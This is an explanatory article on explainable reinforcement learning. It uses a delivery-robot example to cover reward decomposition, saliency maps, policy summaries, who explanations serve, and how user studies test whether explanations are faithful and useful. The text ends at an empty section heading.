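# Evaluating whether explanations of reinforcement learning policies help their intended users

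## What is a reinforcement learning policy, and how is one explained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in each situation. Researchers have trained policies to play Go, chess and Atari video games, to drive cars and to plan medical treatment. Most of these systems store the policy in a neural network, and a person who inspects the network's many parameters learns almost nothing about why the agent acted as it did.

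Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents understandable to people. The field has grown quickly, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviewed more than 250 papers. Most of them offer a way to produce an explanation. Determining whether an explanation helps an engineer, a physician or a passer-by do anything better requires evidence about people as well as about algorithms.

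### States, actions, rewards and values

A delivery robot carrying a parcel through an office building reaches a fork. The left route is longer and follows a quiet service corridor, while the right route is a short cut through a crowded lobby. The state is the information the robot can use to choose an action at that moment, such as its position and its camera image. Its possible actions are to turn left or right. The designers have given it a reward of +10 for handing over the parcel and a penalty for bumping into anyone. The robot's policy, usually written π, maps each state to an action or, in some systems, to a probability for each action.

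The robot does not learn to chase the next reward. It learns to maximise the return, which is the total reward over the whole run, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Because chance plays a part in what happens, the quantity to maximise is an average, the expected return, which Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, defines in essence as

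$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here τ is one possible run of states and actions under the policy, r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and E denotes the average over all such runs, weighted by their probability. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 counts for about 9 if it arrives after ten steps and about 6 if it arrives after fifty.

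The action value, Q(s,a), applies this idea to a single choice. It is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Many agents learn estimates of these values and simply take the action with the highest one. At the fork the robot's estimates look like this:

| | Delivery | Collision risk | Action value Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +6 | −1 | 5 |
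| Right | +9 | −6 | 3 |
| Left minus right | −3 | +5 | +2 |

So the robot goes left. The figures are its estimates, and they may be wrong. If it trained only on busy weekdays, it may badly overrate the danger of the lobby on a Sunday. An explanation that correctly reports the −6 is then faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drives the policy, even though the policy is mistaken.

### Why a policy is harder to explain than a classifier

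Most research on explaining machine learning has dealt with classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as a program that labels X-ray images as healthy or diseased. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) point out in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that a classifier and a policy both take in many features and produce one output. A technique that scores how much each feature contributed to a classifier's label can therefore do the same for a robot's decision to turn left. Several well-known techniques have been adapted from classifiers to policies in this way.

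However, the reasons for an action often lie outside the present input. The robot is at this fork only because of turns it took earlier, and left is the better choice because of a delivery some fifty steps away. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of an agent that must open a lock with a key of the same colour. It heads for the blue lock because it picked up the blue key some time ago, but a list of the features of its current square would leave that out. An agent may also be weighing one objective against another or reacting to an unexpected event. A practical obstacle is that some methods for explaining classifiers use the labelled training data, which has no natural equivalent in reinforcement learning.

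The missing labels also matter for evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the agent isn't given the correct action but receives a reward after acting, which may be delayed, sparse or noisy. A radiologist can often find out whether the patient in the X-ray was ill, but nobody has marked "left" as the right answer at the fork. Whether the robot arrives safely or hits someone in the service corridor, that outcome alone doesn't show whether left was a better choice than the lobby. A high return doesn't show this either, since designers can write the reward badly. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.

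### Explanations of one decision

A local explanation explains one decision, such as the robot's left turn. A global explanation describes the policy as a whole, including what the robot does at forks the user has never seen. Three common forms of explanation are local.

A saliency map is a heat map over the image the agent acts on, brightest where the image mattered most for the action. One way to compute it is to blur a small patch, run the policy again, record how much its output changes, and repeat across the image. Another way is to use the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel but require access to the network's internals. For a chess program, Puri and colleagues removed pieces from the board and counted a piece as important only if removing it affected the chosen move in particular. On the robot's camera image, the map would presumably be brightest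 over the people in the lobby.

Saliency maps can help a developer find out why an agent performs poorly. Gajcin and Dusparic recount that Greydanus and colleagues used them to examine an agent that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man badly, and found that it was paying no attention to the ghosts. But a bright patch over the lobby in a saliency map does not show whether the people there counted for or against turning right. Gajcin and Dusparic also object more generally that the method confines the explanation to the current state and ignores the agent's plan or goal.

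Reward decomposition does show which action each consideration favored. The designers split the reward into meaningful types, here delivery and collision, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type. These values add up to Q. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) displays them as "reward bars", one for each type. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) subtracts the values for one action from those for another and calls the result a reward difference explanation. The bottom row of the table shows these differences for the robot, which gives up 3 points on delivery and gains 5 on collision risk by going left.

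Two bars are easy to read, but a reward can have many more types. Juozapaitis and Koul's group give the example of the video game Dota 2, whose reward sums more than ten. They therefore also defined a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined, and just enough of the disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is needed. The robot's explanation is already minimal because its single advantage of 5 outweighs its single disadvantage of 3.

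The bars can mislead if the agent learns each part on its own. Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated this with an earlier method that trains each part as if the agent would pursue only that type of reward from then on. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its value for gold was calculated as if it would fetch the gold later, and its value for treasure as if it would still take the treasure, so the sum was higher for staying put than for finishing. They fixed this by updating every part using the action that the agent as a whole would take next, and proved that the parts then converge to the correct values when the agent stores its values in a table. Even correct bars don't show how likely or how severe a bad outcome is. A 30 per cent chance of a collision with a reward of −20 and a 3 per cent chance of one with a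 reward of −200 both come to −6, but a building manager might feel very differently about the two.

Counterfactual explanations answer the question "why left rather than right?" by showing what would have been different. A counterfactual state is a situation close to the real one in which the agent would have chosen the other action. The robot switches to the right route once that route's collision term rises above −4, so a suitable counterfactual is the same fork with a half-empty lobby, where the term is, say, −3 and the right route is worth 6. If the state is an image, a generative model usually has to produce the altered picture, and the result does not always make sense. For example, Saulières reproduces a counterfactual for Ms. Pac-Man from which Ms. Pac-Man is missing. He found only five papers on counterfactual states, compared with 32 on saliency maps.

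A counterfactual action sequence keeps the state, changes the action and shows what would follow. The user watches the robot turn right, cross the lobby, brush past two people and arrive forty steps sooner. The user therefore sees distant consequences that they would have to imagine if given only a counterfactual state. Saulières puts explanations of sequences in a separate class, between those of single actions and those of whole policies, but an explanation is local when the comparison starts from one choice, as it does here.

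### Explanations of the whole policy

The most direct way to convey a policy is to show the agent at work, and the difficulty is choosing what to show, since hours of a robot rolling down empty corridors teach very little. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed an algorithm that selects short clips of behaviour. It scores the importance of each state as the gap between the best and the worst action value available there:

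$$I(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

At the fork, the gap is 5 − 3 = 2. In an empty corridor, the gap between speeding up and slowing down might be only 0.1. The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps a fixed number of the most important states, discarding the least important when it finds a more important one. Each clip shows an important state and the moments around it. A variant compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary to avoid showing several clips of similar situations, such as the same crowded lobby.

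Such a summary is global but selective. The viewer sees what the robot does when, by its own estimates, the choice matters most, and has to work out the reasons. If those estimates are poor, the selection will be poor too. Gajcin and Dusparic also note that the score is sensitive to how many actions the agent has.

A surrogate is a second, simpler model that imitates the policy in a form people can read. Researchers record what the agent does in many states, then fit a decision tree to the record or search for a short program that behaves the same way. The robot's tree might begin with the rule "if there are more than six people in the lobby, turn left; otherwise, turn right." The tree is a global explanation because it specifies an action for every state, but a user can also trace a single path through it to explain one decision.

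A surrogate may imitate the policy poorly, so someone who studies it may understand the surrogate very well and still be wrong about the policy. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a tree that Coppens and colleagues fitted to an agent in a Mario game. A deeper tree earned more reward, but its paths were longer and harder to follow, and it still failed to match the original agent. One way to avoid this problem is to train the policy as a tree, a set of rules or a program from the start, so that the policy itself is the explanation. Saulières counts 54 papers that build readable policies directly and 34 that build surrogates, half of them decision trees.

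Generated text can be local or global. The simplest kind fills in a template using the agent's numbers: "I turned left because the lower collision risk outweighs the later delivery." This puts reward decomposition into words and is as faithful as the numbers behind it. Other systems learn to write explanations from human examples. Ehsan and colleagues collected explanations that people gave for an agent's actions and trained a model to produce similar ones. This training favours sentences that sound like a person's, so the output may read well but have little to do with the agent's numbers. *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises a whole policy in text instead of explaining single actions, and uses HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline in its user study.

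*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) also combines the two scopes, pairing clips that show where important choices arise with reward bars that break each choice down.

### The vocabulary of user studies

Suppose researchers want to know whether reward bars help people predict which way the robot will turn. They show each participant ten forks and count the correct predictions. One group sees only video of the robot, and the other sees the same video with the bars. Each version is called a *condition*, and the people who see the video alone are the *control group*. Without a control group, an average of seven correct predictions out of ten would not show that the bars helped, because people might score seven just by watching the video. The comparison is fair only if the researchers assign participants to the two conditions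 at random.

In a *between-subjects* design, each person takes part in one condition. In a *within-subjects* design, each person takes part in all of them. This cancels out differences in ability between people, but practice in one condition can carry over into the next, so researchers usually vary the order.

In many studies, people also rate statements such as "I understand why the robot turned left" on a *Likert scale*, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 or 7 (strongly agree).

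Two figures then describe the difference between the groups. The *effect size* measures how large the difference is. A common version divides the difference between the averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. If the group with bars averages 7.5, the control group averages 6.5 and the standard deviation is 2, the effect size is 0.5. The *p-value* is the probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance if the bars had no effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value depends heavily on the number of participants. With 30 people in each group, a standard test on these figures gives a p-value of about 0.06. With 100 in each group, it gives less than 0.001, although the effect size is the same.

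## Who are the explanations for?

A study of the robot's reward bars could recruit the engineers who trained it, the porters who send it on its rounds, or people who only share a corridor with it. These groups could learn to predict its turns equally well and still need different explanations, because they have different decisions to make.

### Three users of one robot

A developer decides whether to repair the robot or release it. Suppose the robot keeps avoiding the lobby on Sundays, when the lobby is empty. The reward bars show that the robot overrates the risk of a collision, but she has to find the cause before she can repair it. If the cause is that it was trained only on weekdays, she needs more data. If its camera mistakes pillars for people, she needs a better camera. If she set the collision penalty too high, she has to change the reward.

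A domain expert decides whether to accept the robot's choice or override it. Here the expert is the head porter, who has run the building's deliveries for years and can reroute the robot from her desk. She can't repair the policy, but she knows that a conference is about to let out into the service corridor. The explanation has to let her compare the reasons for the robot's choice with what she knows. It also has to be less convincing when the choice is wrong, because explanations that make every choice sound equally sensible won't help her pick the ones to override.

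A lay user decides whether to rely on the robot or how to work beside it. An accountant with an urgent contract can hand it to the robot or carry it herself, so she needs to know when the robot is likely to fail. A visitor who meets the robot in the corridor has to choose a side to pass on, and has about two seconds to find out where the robot will go next.

Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, link similar groups to stages of an agent's lifecycle. During development, reinforcement learning specialists need explanations they can compare between versions, including simple ones for quick checks and exhaustive ones for detailed inspection. During evaluation, domain experts judge whether the agent is ready, so developers do not decide alone whether to release it. After deployment, end users need quick, concise explanations that do not disrupt what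 they are doing.

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides people differently, into developers, validators, operators and subjects. It warns against sorting them by professional title, since a developer and a data scientist may both want to understand the model better. The decision a person faces is a better guide to the explanation they need than their title is. When the head porter advises the building's owner on buying ten more robots, she needs to know how the robot behaves over many weeks, so an explanation of why it turned left today is of little use to her.

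The right explanation also depends on what the person already knows. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a man with lung disease who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to be told what particles from the incinerator do to the lungs, while someone who knows about the particles needs to be told where he lives. Similarly, a porter who can see the crowd in the lobby needs to be told how heavily the robot is penalized for collisions, while the developer who set that penalty needs to be told about the crowd.

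### What developers asked for

For *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten practitioners before building LangXRL, a system that explains an agent's decisions in sentences. All ten often used XRL methods in their work in recommender systems, game design, research, wind farm control and autonomous driving. In half-hour video calls, the researchers asked the practitioners which methods they used and why, what they thought of them and how they would improve them. Two researchers coded the transcripts separately and then agreed on the themes.

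One of the practitioners' three goals was to detect abnormal decisions. This is hard because a decision that looks strange may be a mistake or a smarter choice than the engineer would have made. A persuasive reason for the decision helps the engineer tell which it is.

Another goal was to find a model's limitations in order to design a better one. One participant's self-driving cars kept colliding in roundabouts. The explanations indicated that the agent was treating the roundabout as an intersection and failing to find the traffic lights, so the team added a separate module for roundabouts. Another participant used a saliency map on an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, saw that it was attending to useless background, and changed the algorithm.

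The remaining goal was to support end users, mainly by helping them trust the agent to the right degree. If a car keeps its speed while a pedestrian crosses the road, the driver needs to know whether the system has worked out that a collision is impossible or has ignored the pedestrian.

Wu and colleagues also drew four pitfalls from the participants' complaints, which they blame on research that puts algorithms before users:

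- *Simplism* is a summary of behaviour without the reasoning. It arises when a surrogate is too simple for the policy. One participant's surrogate kept producing lines such as "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B", and was obviously wrong about the more sophisticated moves.
- *Parochialism* is an explanation method that works only in some situations. One method did well on the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge but not across all the games its user tried.
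- *Subjectivism* is an explanation that doesn't match what the policy can do. It arises when a model learns from explanations that human observers wrote. One such model attributed a car's acceleration to a worry that the next green light would be short. The engineer suspected that the road simply went downhill.
- *Formalism* is an explanation too abstract or mathematical for its reader. One participant had to teach end users how saliency maps worked every time he or she presented them.

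These are first-hand reports of what developers want, and the roundabout case shows an explanation leading to a repair. But the reports come from only ten people, all regular users of XRL, so they leave out anyone who tried such methods and gave up. The evidence on end users is weaker. Wu and colleagues argue that all four pitfalls harm end-user support, but at this stage they interviewed no end users and relied on what developers said about end users. They included end users when they later tested LangXRL.

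### What a lay user can change

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, argue that developers and lay users need different explanations because they can act on them in different ways. They start from actionability, an explanation's capacity to change what people do. Developers usually act by correcting the algorithm or the training. Lay users can change neither, but they can change the agent's surroundings, so an explanation for them should give a counterfactual state that shows what to change.

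In one example, a user doesn't realise that a pallet's colour matters to a robot. The explanation is a picture of a scene in which the robot would have behaved as the user wished, and the user can rearrange the real scene to match.

This argument needs a qualification, because users can't bring about every counterfactual state. The delivery robot would turn right if the lobby were half empty, but the accountant can't send the crowd away. She can move a parked trolley if one is narrowing the passage, or send the parcel an hour later. A method that looks only for the nearest state with a different action may miss both options, so it would have to search among changes the user can make. These include changes to the user's own plans. A warning that the robot is often late on conference days gives the accountant no control over the robot, but it does give her a good reason to carry the contract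 herself.

Singh and colleagues add that the approach depends on a robust policy, since a brittle one might not respond sensibly to the rearranged scene. Their experiment tested whether people could identify the cause of a failure. They hypothesize that people would then correct it, but they did not test this.

### Papers that blur their audience

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey by Puiutta and Veith, found that XRL methods often neglect the human side and called for explanations adapted to non-expert users. This neglect also shows in how researchers classify the field. Saulières sorts papers by what a method explains and how, but not by who the explanation is for. He does argue, however, that developers of a method should take its end users into account, whether domain experts, developers or lay people.

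If a paper doesn't say who its explanations are for, the most likely audience is its authors. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) notes that researchers often develop explanations from their own point of view, and that an explanation that is reasonable for a developer may not suit a user or a domain expert.

Other papers name several audiences at once. *xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph of an agent's behaviour with estimates of reward and risk. The graph is meant for practitioners who must decide whether to intervene, end users who don't know reinforcement learning, and developers who must find and patch weaknesses. The 270 participants were second-year university students from various subjects and people recruited through the website Prolific. The researchers screened them for relevant background and put the key terms into lay language.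 Participants predicted what an agent would do and picked the safer of two agents, which gives some evidence about end users. The researchers showed that the repair is possible by using the graph to attack an agent and then patching it themselves, but they didn't test whether outside developers could use the graph to find a fault.

The people who test an explanation can also differ from those who need it. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the owners and operators of real systems need reassurance about a controller's intentions and insight into its failures. To measure explainability, however, they suggest experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. An online worker can show whether a description of a data centre's cooling policy is readable, but has no experience of operating the cooling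 system.

The problem is avoidable. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses people who are not AI experts and reports studies with them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* also states its intended audience.

### PolicyExplainer and the "non-expert"

"Non-expert" can cover very different users. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, a visual interface for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. Users click an action to ask why the agent took it, drag to a different action to ask why the agent did not take that one, or click an icon to ask when the agent takes an action in general.

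The answers come from a surrogate decision tree. The interface answers "why?" by showing the conditions on the path to the chosen action. It answers "why not?" by finding the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and showing the conditions for both. It answers "when?" by showing the three rules for that action that cover the most states. The tree reproduced the policy with at least 99 per cent accuracy because the researchers fitted it as closely as they could to a list of all the states they were using.

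One task was to recommend treatment for patients with HIV. The agent chooses no drugs, one of two types of drug, or both. It receives six measurements, which cover healthy and infected immune cells of two kinds, free virus, and the immune response. The obvious intended user is a physician who has to accept or override the recommendation.

Most of the people who shaped and tested PolicyExplainer were different from its intended users. Mishra and colleagues based its design requirements on the literature and on emails and a survey with three reinforcement learning researchers. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning then compared it with text explanations, using states from a taxi game in which the agent fetches a passenger on a five-by-five grid. The students said when they thought they had understood an explanation and later rated how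 easy the explanations were to understand, but the study did not test whether they had understood correctly. They rated PolicyExplainer far higher than the text, which some of them gave up trying to read. They saw the drug task only in a later ten-minute session of free exploration, which did not include the text version.

Three researchers in HIV and vaccinology also tried the interface over several weeks, mainly on the drug task. In some sessions a visualisation expert operated it at their direction. They found the interface clearer than the text, and one noticed that the agent seemed to give similar patients the same drugs. The students had asked for tutorials, but one researcher wanted the agent to adapt to the physician's response, and another wanted confidence values instead of action values. No test required the researchers to accept or reject a recommendation.

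Mishra and colleagues conclude that the visual explanations increased trust, including among domain experts. The claim about experts rests on comments from three people, and the measured advantage comes from computer science students working on a taxi problem. Higher trust would not be enough anyway, because a physician also needs to distrust the agent when it is wrong. None of the six measurements covers side effects or drug resistance. A physician might object to a recommendation on those grounds, while a student could follow the same rule perfectly without noticing a problem.

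### Can one explanation serve everybody?

The case for a universal explanation is that everyone is asking about the same policy. People need little training to understand plain language, and an interface can hide the details until someone wants them. LangXRL, for example, shows a sentence about each decision and lets users open the history behind it and edit what the agent saw.

Wu and colleagues interviewed one developer who used a saliency map to improve a StarCraft agent and another whose end users could not interpret such maps unaided. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that people with and without technical knowledge of computing perceived explanations markedly differently, particularly in confidence and understandability. This finding comes from a qualitative analysis of a case study and concerns perception, so it doesn't prove that either group would make worse decisions.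 The paper proposes a more direct test, which would give engineers and lay riders of self-driving cars the same explanation.

Some of the requirements that Retzlaff and colleagues list also conflict. An explanation can't be both exhaustive for a developer and instantly readable for a passer-by. Layering the explanation eases this conflict only for users with the time and knowledge to open the layers.

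It is more plausible that one calculation can serve everybody through different displays. The robot's developer could see all its action values alongside its training data. The same values could produce the message "lobby crowded, high collision risk" for the head porter, beside a button for changing the route, and a light for the visitor on the side to which the robot is about to turn. Even so, good results with the porter's display would not show whether visitors notice the light.

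### When lay people can stand in for experts

Researchers have good reasons to recruit lay people even when their explanations are meant for experts. Lay people cost less to recruit. Singh and colleagues paid their 70 participants about $330 in total, judging by the hourly rate, bonus and median completion time. That would buy very little of a physician's time. Lay people are also numerous enough to fill several conditions, whereas Mishra and colleagues had three HIV researchers, too few to compare conditions meaningfully.

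The scientific argument for studies with lay people is that much of human cognition is general. Physicians and students can both hold only a few conditions in mind at once, and both can misread a cluttered chart. Saulières describes a well-known scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that distinguishes evaluation by experts in the end task, evaluation by lay people, and computed scores that need no participants.

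Lay participants are a sensible choice for questions that don't depend on expertise, such as whether people can tell which reward bar is longer or follow a rule with five conditions. If most of them can't, the designers have found a problem without having to recruit experts, although an expert who already knows the terms might cope. When the explanations are meant for lay people, these participants are the intended users rather than stand-ins for them.

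Lay participants can't stand in for experts when the decision draws on knowledge they lack. A lay person can't judge whether withholding drugs suits a particular patient, or trace the robot's avoidance of the lobby to its training data. Experts also already have opinions. A head porter may dismiss a correct explanation because it contradicts twenty years of habit, while a student would accept it. Lay participants may therefore get less from an explanation than experts would, because they miss its meaning, or more, because they have no rival view to give up. Researchers can't correct for the difference without testing at least some of the intended users.

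## How often is usefulness tested, and what follows when it is not?

Most papers that propose a way to explain a policy do not test it on people. Saulières examined 238 papers that fall directly within XRL and found that 55 of them, or 23 per cent, included a user study. The share that tested usefulness is probably lower, because a user study may only ask people for their opinions.

### What the surveys counted

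Saulières's survey appeared in October 2026 but covers papers only up to 2024, so his figure leaves out the most recent work. The same number of papers, 55, compared their explanations with those of another XRL method, though they are not necessarily the same papers. Such a comparison need not involve people. For example, one benchmark he describes scores methods on faithfulness, stability and computation time.

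In an earlier survey of 49 papers, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) wrote that it is hard to measure whether an explanation gives its audience any insight and how much mental effort it demands, but that assessing both is invaluable. Saulières notes that the same researchers also remarked in a 2024 survey on how few papers include user studies.

Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed 520 search results to 25 studies and named the lack of user studies as a limitation of the field. They found that 16 of the 25 drew their examples from video games. It is easy to try out a method in a game, but games rarely have an intended user with a decision to make.

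Bekkemoen reviewed 189 studies and concluded that most evaluate their methods without people. He gives no total for user studies but marks each study that ran one, and the share varies widely by type of method. Only 2 of the 18 studies that train a readable policy from the start, such as a decision tree or a short program, ran a user study. None of the 16 that build a measure of feature importance into the agent did. But 10 of the 14 entries for methods that pick out important moments from a trained agent's behaviour, as HIGHLIGHTS does, include a user study. Researchers seem to expect to show video summaries to somebody, but they seem more willing to assume that people can read rules and heat maps.

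Explainability research outside reinforcement learning has the same gap. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 papers from three large machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 11 per cent of the papers included user studies, 56 per cent claimed to have tested faithfulness, and 76 per cent demonstrated or discussed a concrete benefit of explainability.

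The 11 per cent figure is rough. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88 per cent of them, so the error rate is about as large as the share they were measuring. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Some of the 617 papers study the internal workings of neural networks for scientific reasons and are not meant to help users. Moshkovitz and colleagues explicitly exempt such work from most of their criticism, but it is still included in the 617.

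A user study also may not test what the paper claims. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) object that XRL researchers who do recruit participants commonly ask them for ratings, then often declare the explanation a success without testing it on its intended audience or for its intended purpose. For example, if the developers of the delivery robot asked students whether they liked the reward bars, their paper would count as having a user study but would not show whether the bars help a porter.

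### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides evaluations into three levels, and XRL surveys have adopted this scheme.

In *application-grounded* evaluation, real users do the real task. Head porters would supervise deliveries with and without the reward bars, while researchers counted late parcels and collisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened or partial version of the task, which makes it easier to find willing experts. They recommend comparing the explanation with one written by a person. For the porters, this might be a note from a colleague who has watched the robot for a month.

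*Human-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with people, who can be lay people, on a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the system will do, or work out what would have to change for it to do something else. These experiments suit general questions, such as which kind of explanation people understand best when short of time.

*Functionally-grounded* evaluation has no participants. Researchers compute a formal property as a proxy for quality, such as the number of rules in a surrogate or how often the surrogate agrees with the policy. These scores alone can't show whether an explanation that scores better is better for anyone.

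The scheme describes the top level in terms of domain experts, but it matters more that the participants and the task are the real ones. For the light that shows which way the robot is about to turn, the application-grounded test needs ordinary visitors in a corridor, not a professor of robotics.

A higher level doesn't guarantee better evidence, since a careless trial with three porters may be less informative than a careful experiment with a hundred students. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the levels to inform each other, with studies of real work showing which features a simplified task has to keep, and proxies tracking what happens in real use. A researcher who reports that a tree has only twelve rules relies on someone else having shown that people can use twelve rules of that kind. In XRL, where most evaluations are functionally grounded, that study will often not exist.

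### From a faithful explanation to a useful one

Suppose the robot's developers publish a paper on its reward bars. They could make four claims, each needing evidence that the previous one does not.

| What the developers showed | What they may write |
|---|---|
| The bars match the values the robot uses to choose its turn | "The bars accurately report the robot's estimates." |
| People who saw the bars predicted its turns at new forks better than people who didn't | "The bars help people understand how the robot chooses." |
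| Porters with the bars overrode more bad turns, and no more good ones, than porters without them | "The bars help porters decide when to override the robot." |
| Porters with the bars did better than porters who only got a warning that the lobby was crowded | "The bars help porters more than a simple warning does." |

The claims in the last three rows hold for people like those tested, using a similar robot. For example, if students made the predictions, the second claim applies to students.

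Evidence for a later claim does not make the earlier ones unnecessary. Even if the bars help porters override the robot more wisely, it still matters whether the bars are faithful. An unfaithful display can help. A panel that flashed red whenever the lobby was full would improve some decisions even if the robot had no camera and avoided the lobby for a different reason. But the porters would have learned something false about the robot, and the panel would mislead them as soon as the robot's real reason no longer coincided with a full lobby. Moshkovitz and colleagues sensibly hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases but never sufficient.

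An unfaithful explanation can also do harm if it is convincing. Milani and colleagues warn that people may trust text learned from human examples even when it does not reflect how the agent decides.

### Faithful but misread

A reader can draw a false conclusion even from a faithful explanation. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how this happens when reinforcement learning researchers interpret saliency maps.

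A survey of 90 papers that cited the main saliency methods for reinforcement learning found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 of them. Every claim treated the bright areas of a saliency map as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only 3 of the 46 came with any further experimental evidence. Some were almost impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

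Atrey and colleagues proposed a standard form for claims based on saliency maps, with three parts: the object highlighted on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour. Researchers can then change the object and check whether the rest of the claim holds. Atrey and colleagues did this with a version of the Atari games that let them set the position of every object. Moving an enemy produces a screen that could occur in the game, whereas saliency methods that blur part of the screen produce images the game would never show.

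Their first case was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. According to a well-known story, agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball through it. In one frame the map was bright around such a tunnel, which seemed to confirm the story. Atrey and colleagues then shifted the bricks sideways, moving the tunnel but leaving it intact. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead it weakened when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel was.

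This result undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels. The agent may still do so, since the experiment measured brightness and not where the agent sent the ball.

The other two cases came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man. The score displayed on the screen was often as bright on the map as the player's own character, possibly because the agent used the score to keep its place along a memorised route. The researchers reset the displayed score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. These changes damaged the agent's play to different degrees, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score over time stayed close to the original pattern in all four conditions. Since the map looked almost the same whether the agent played well or badly, nobody could have inferred from it how the agent was using the score.

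In the last case, enemies seemed to be brighter when they were close to the player, as expected if the agent was monitoring threats. The researchers measured the distances over 1,000 frames and found at best a weak relationship, with correlations between about −0.30 and 0.12 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations shrank to close to zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

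All of this could have happened even if the maps were accurate. They showed how much the network's output changed when part of the picture changed, and the researchers added the interpretations about tunnels, aiming and fear of enemies. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool and cannot support an explanation by themselves. The Amidar example shows why they are useful for exploration, since without the map few people would have thought to check whether the agent was using its own score. Similarly, the developer who concluded from a saliency map that a Ms. Pac-Man agent was ignoring the ghosts had a good hypothesis, which could be tested by moving a ghost and checking whether the agent's actions changed.

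The evidence is limited to three hypotheses and one type of agent in two games, and Atrey and colleagues chose the hypotheses themselves after watching for interesting patterns. They recruited no participants, so they did not measure how often people are misled. Still, the experiments show that a correctly calculated map can be a poor basis for explaining the agent's behavior. Researchers who have only the map can justifiably report which parts of the picture affected the output, but they need an intervention to claim that the agent "has learned to aim at tunnels".

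### Understood but no help with the decision

Suppose that people do read the explanation correctly, and that the robot takes the wrong turn at two forks out of ten. A porter who has studied the bars correctly predicts all ten turns. Although she understands the robot completely, the parcels arrive no sooner, because she lets it carry on each time. To do better, she would have to recognise the two mistakes, which requires information about the building that the robot lacks.

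Developers can get stuck in the same way. Milani and colleagues point out that a method by Dao and colleagues identifies the moments in training that most influenced an agent's decisions, but a developer who knows these moments still doesn't know how to change the training to remove an unwanted behaviour. They think reward decomposition also needs a further step before anyone can act on it, and suggest combining it with a method that traces each of the agent's estimates back to the experiences that produced it. The developer could then trace the robot's overestimate of the danger in the lobby to the weekday crowds it trained on.

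Gyevnar and Towers ask researchers to measure actionability, meaning whether an explanation changes what people do. The change may not be an improvement. If an explanation leads a porter to override every third turn a robot makes, researchers also have to record whether the robot was right each time before they can say that she decided better.

A study that tests only understanding can report that participants could predict the agent's behavior or describe its rule. It can also suggest that this would help someone supervise or repair the agent, but only as a hypothesis. Writers may be tempted to treat understanding as evidence of usefulness because the word seems to include knowing what to do.

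### Helpful but no better than something simpler

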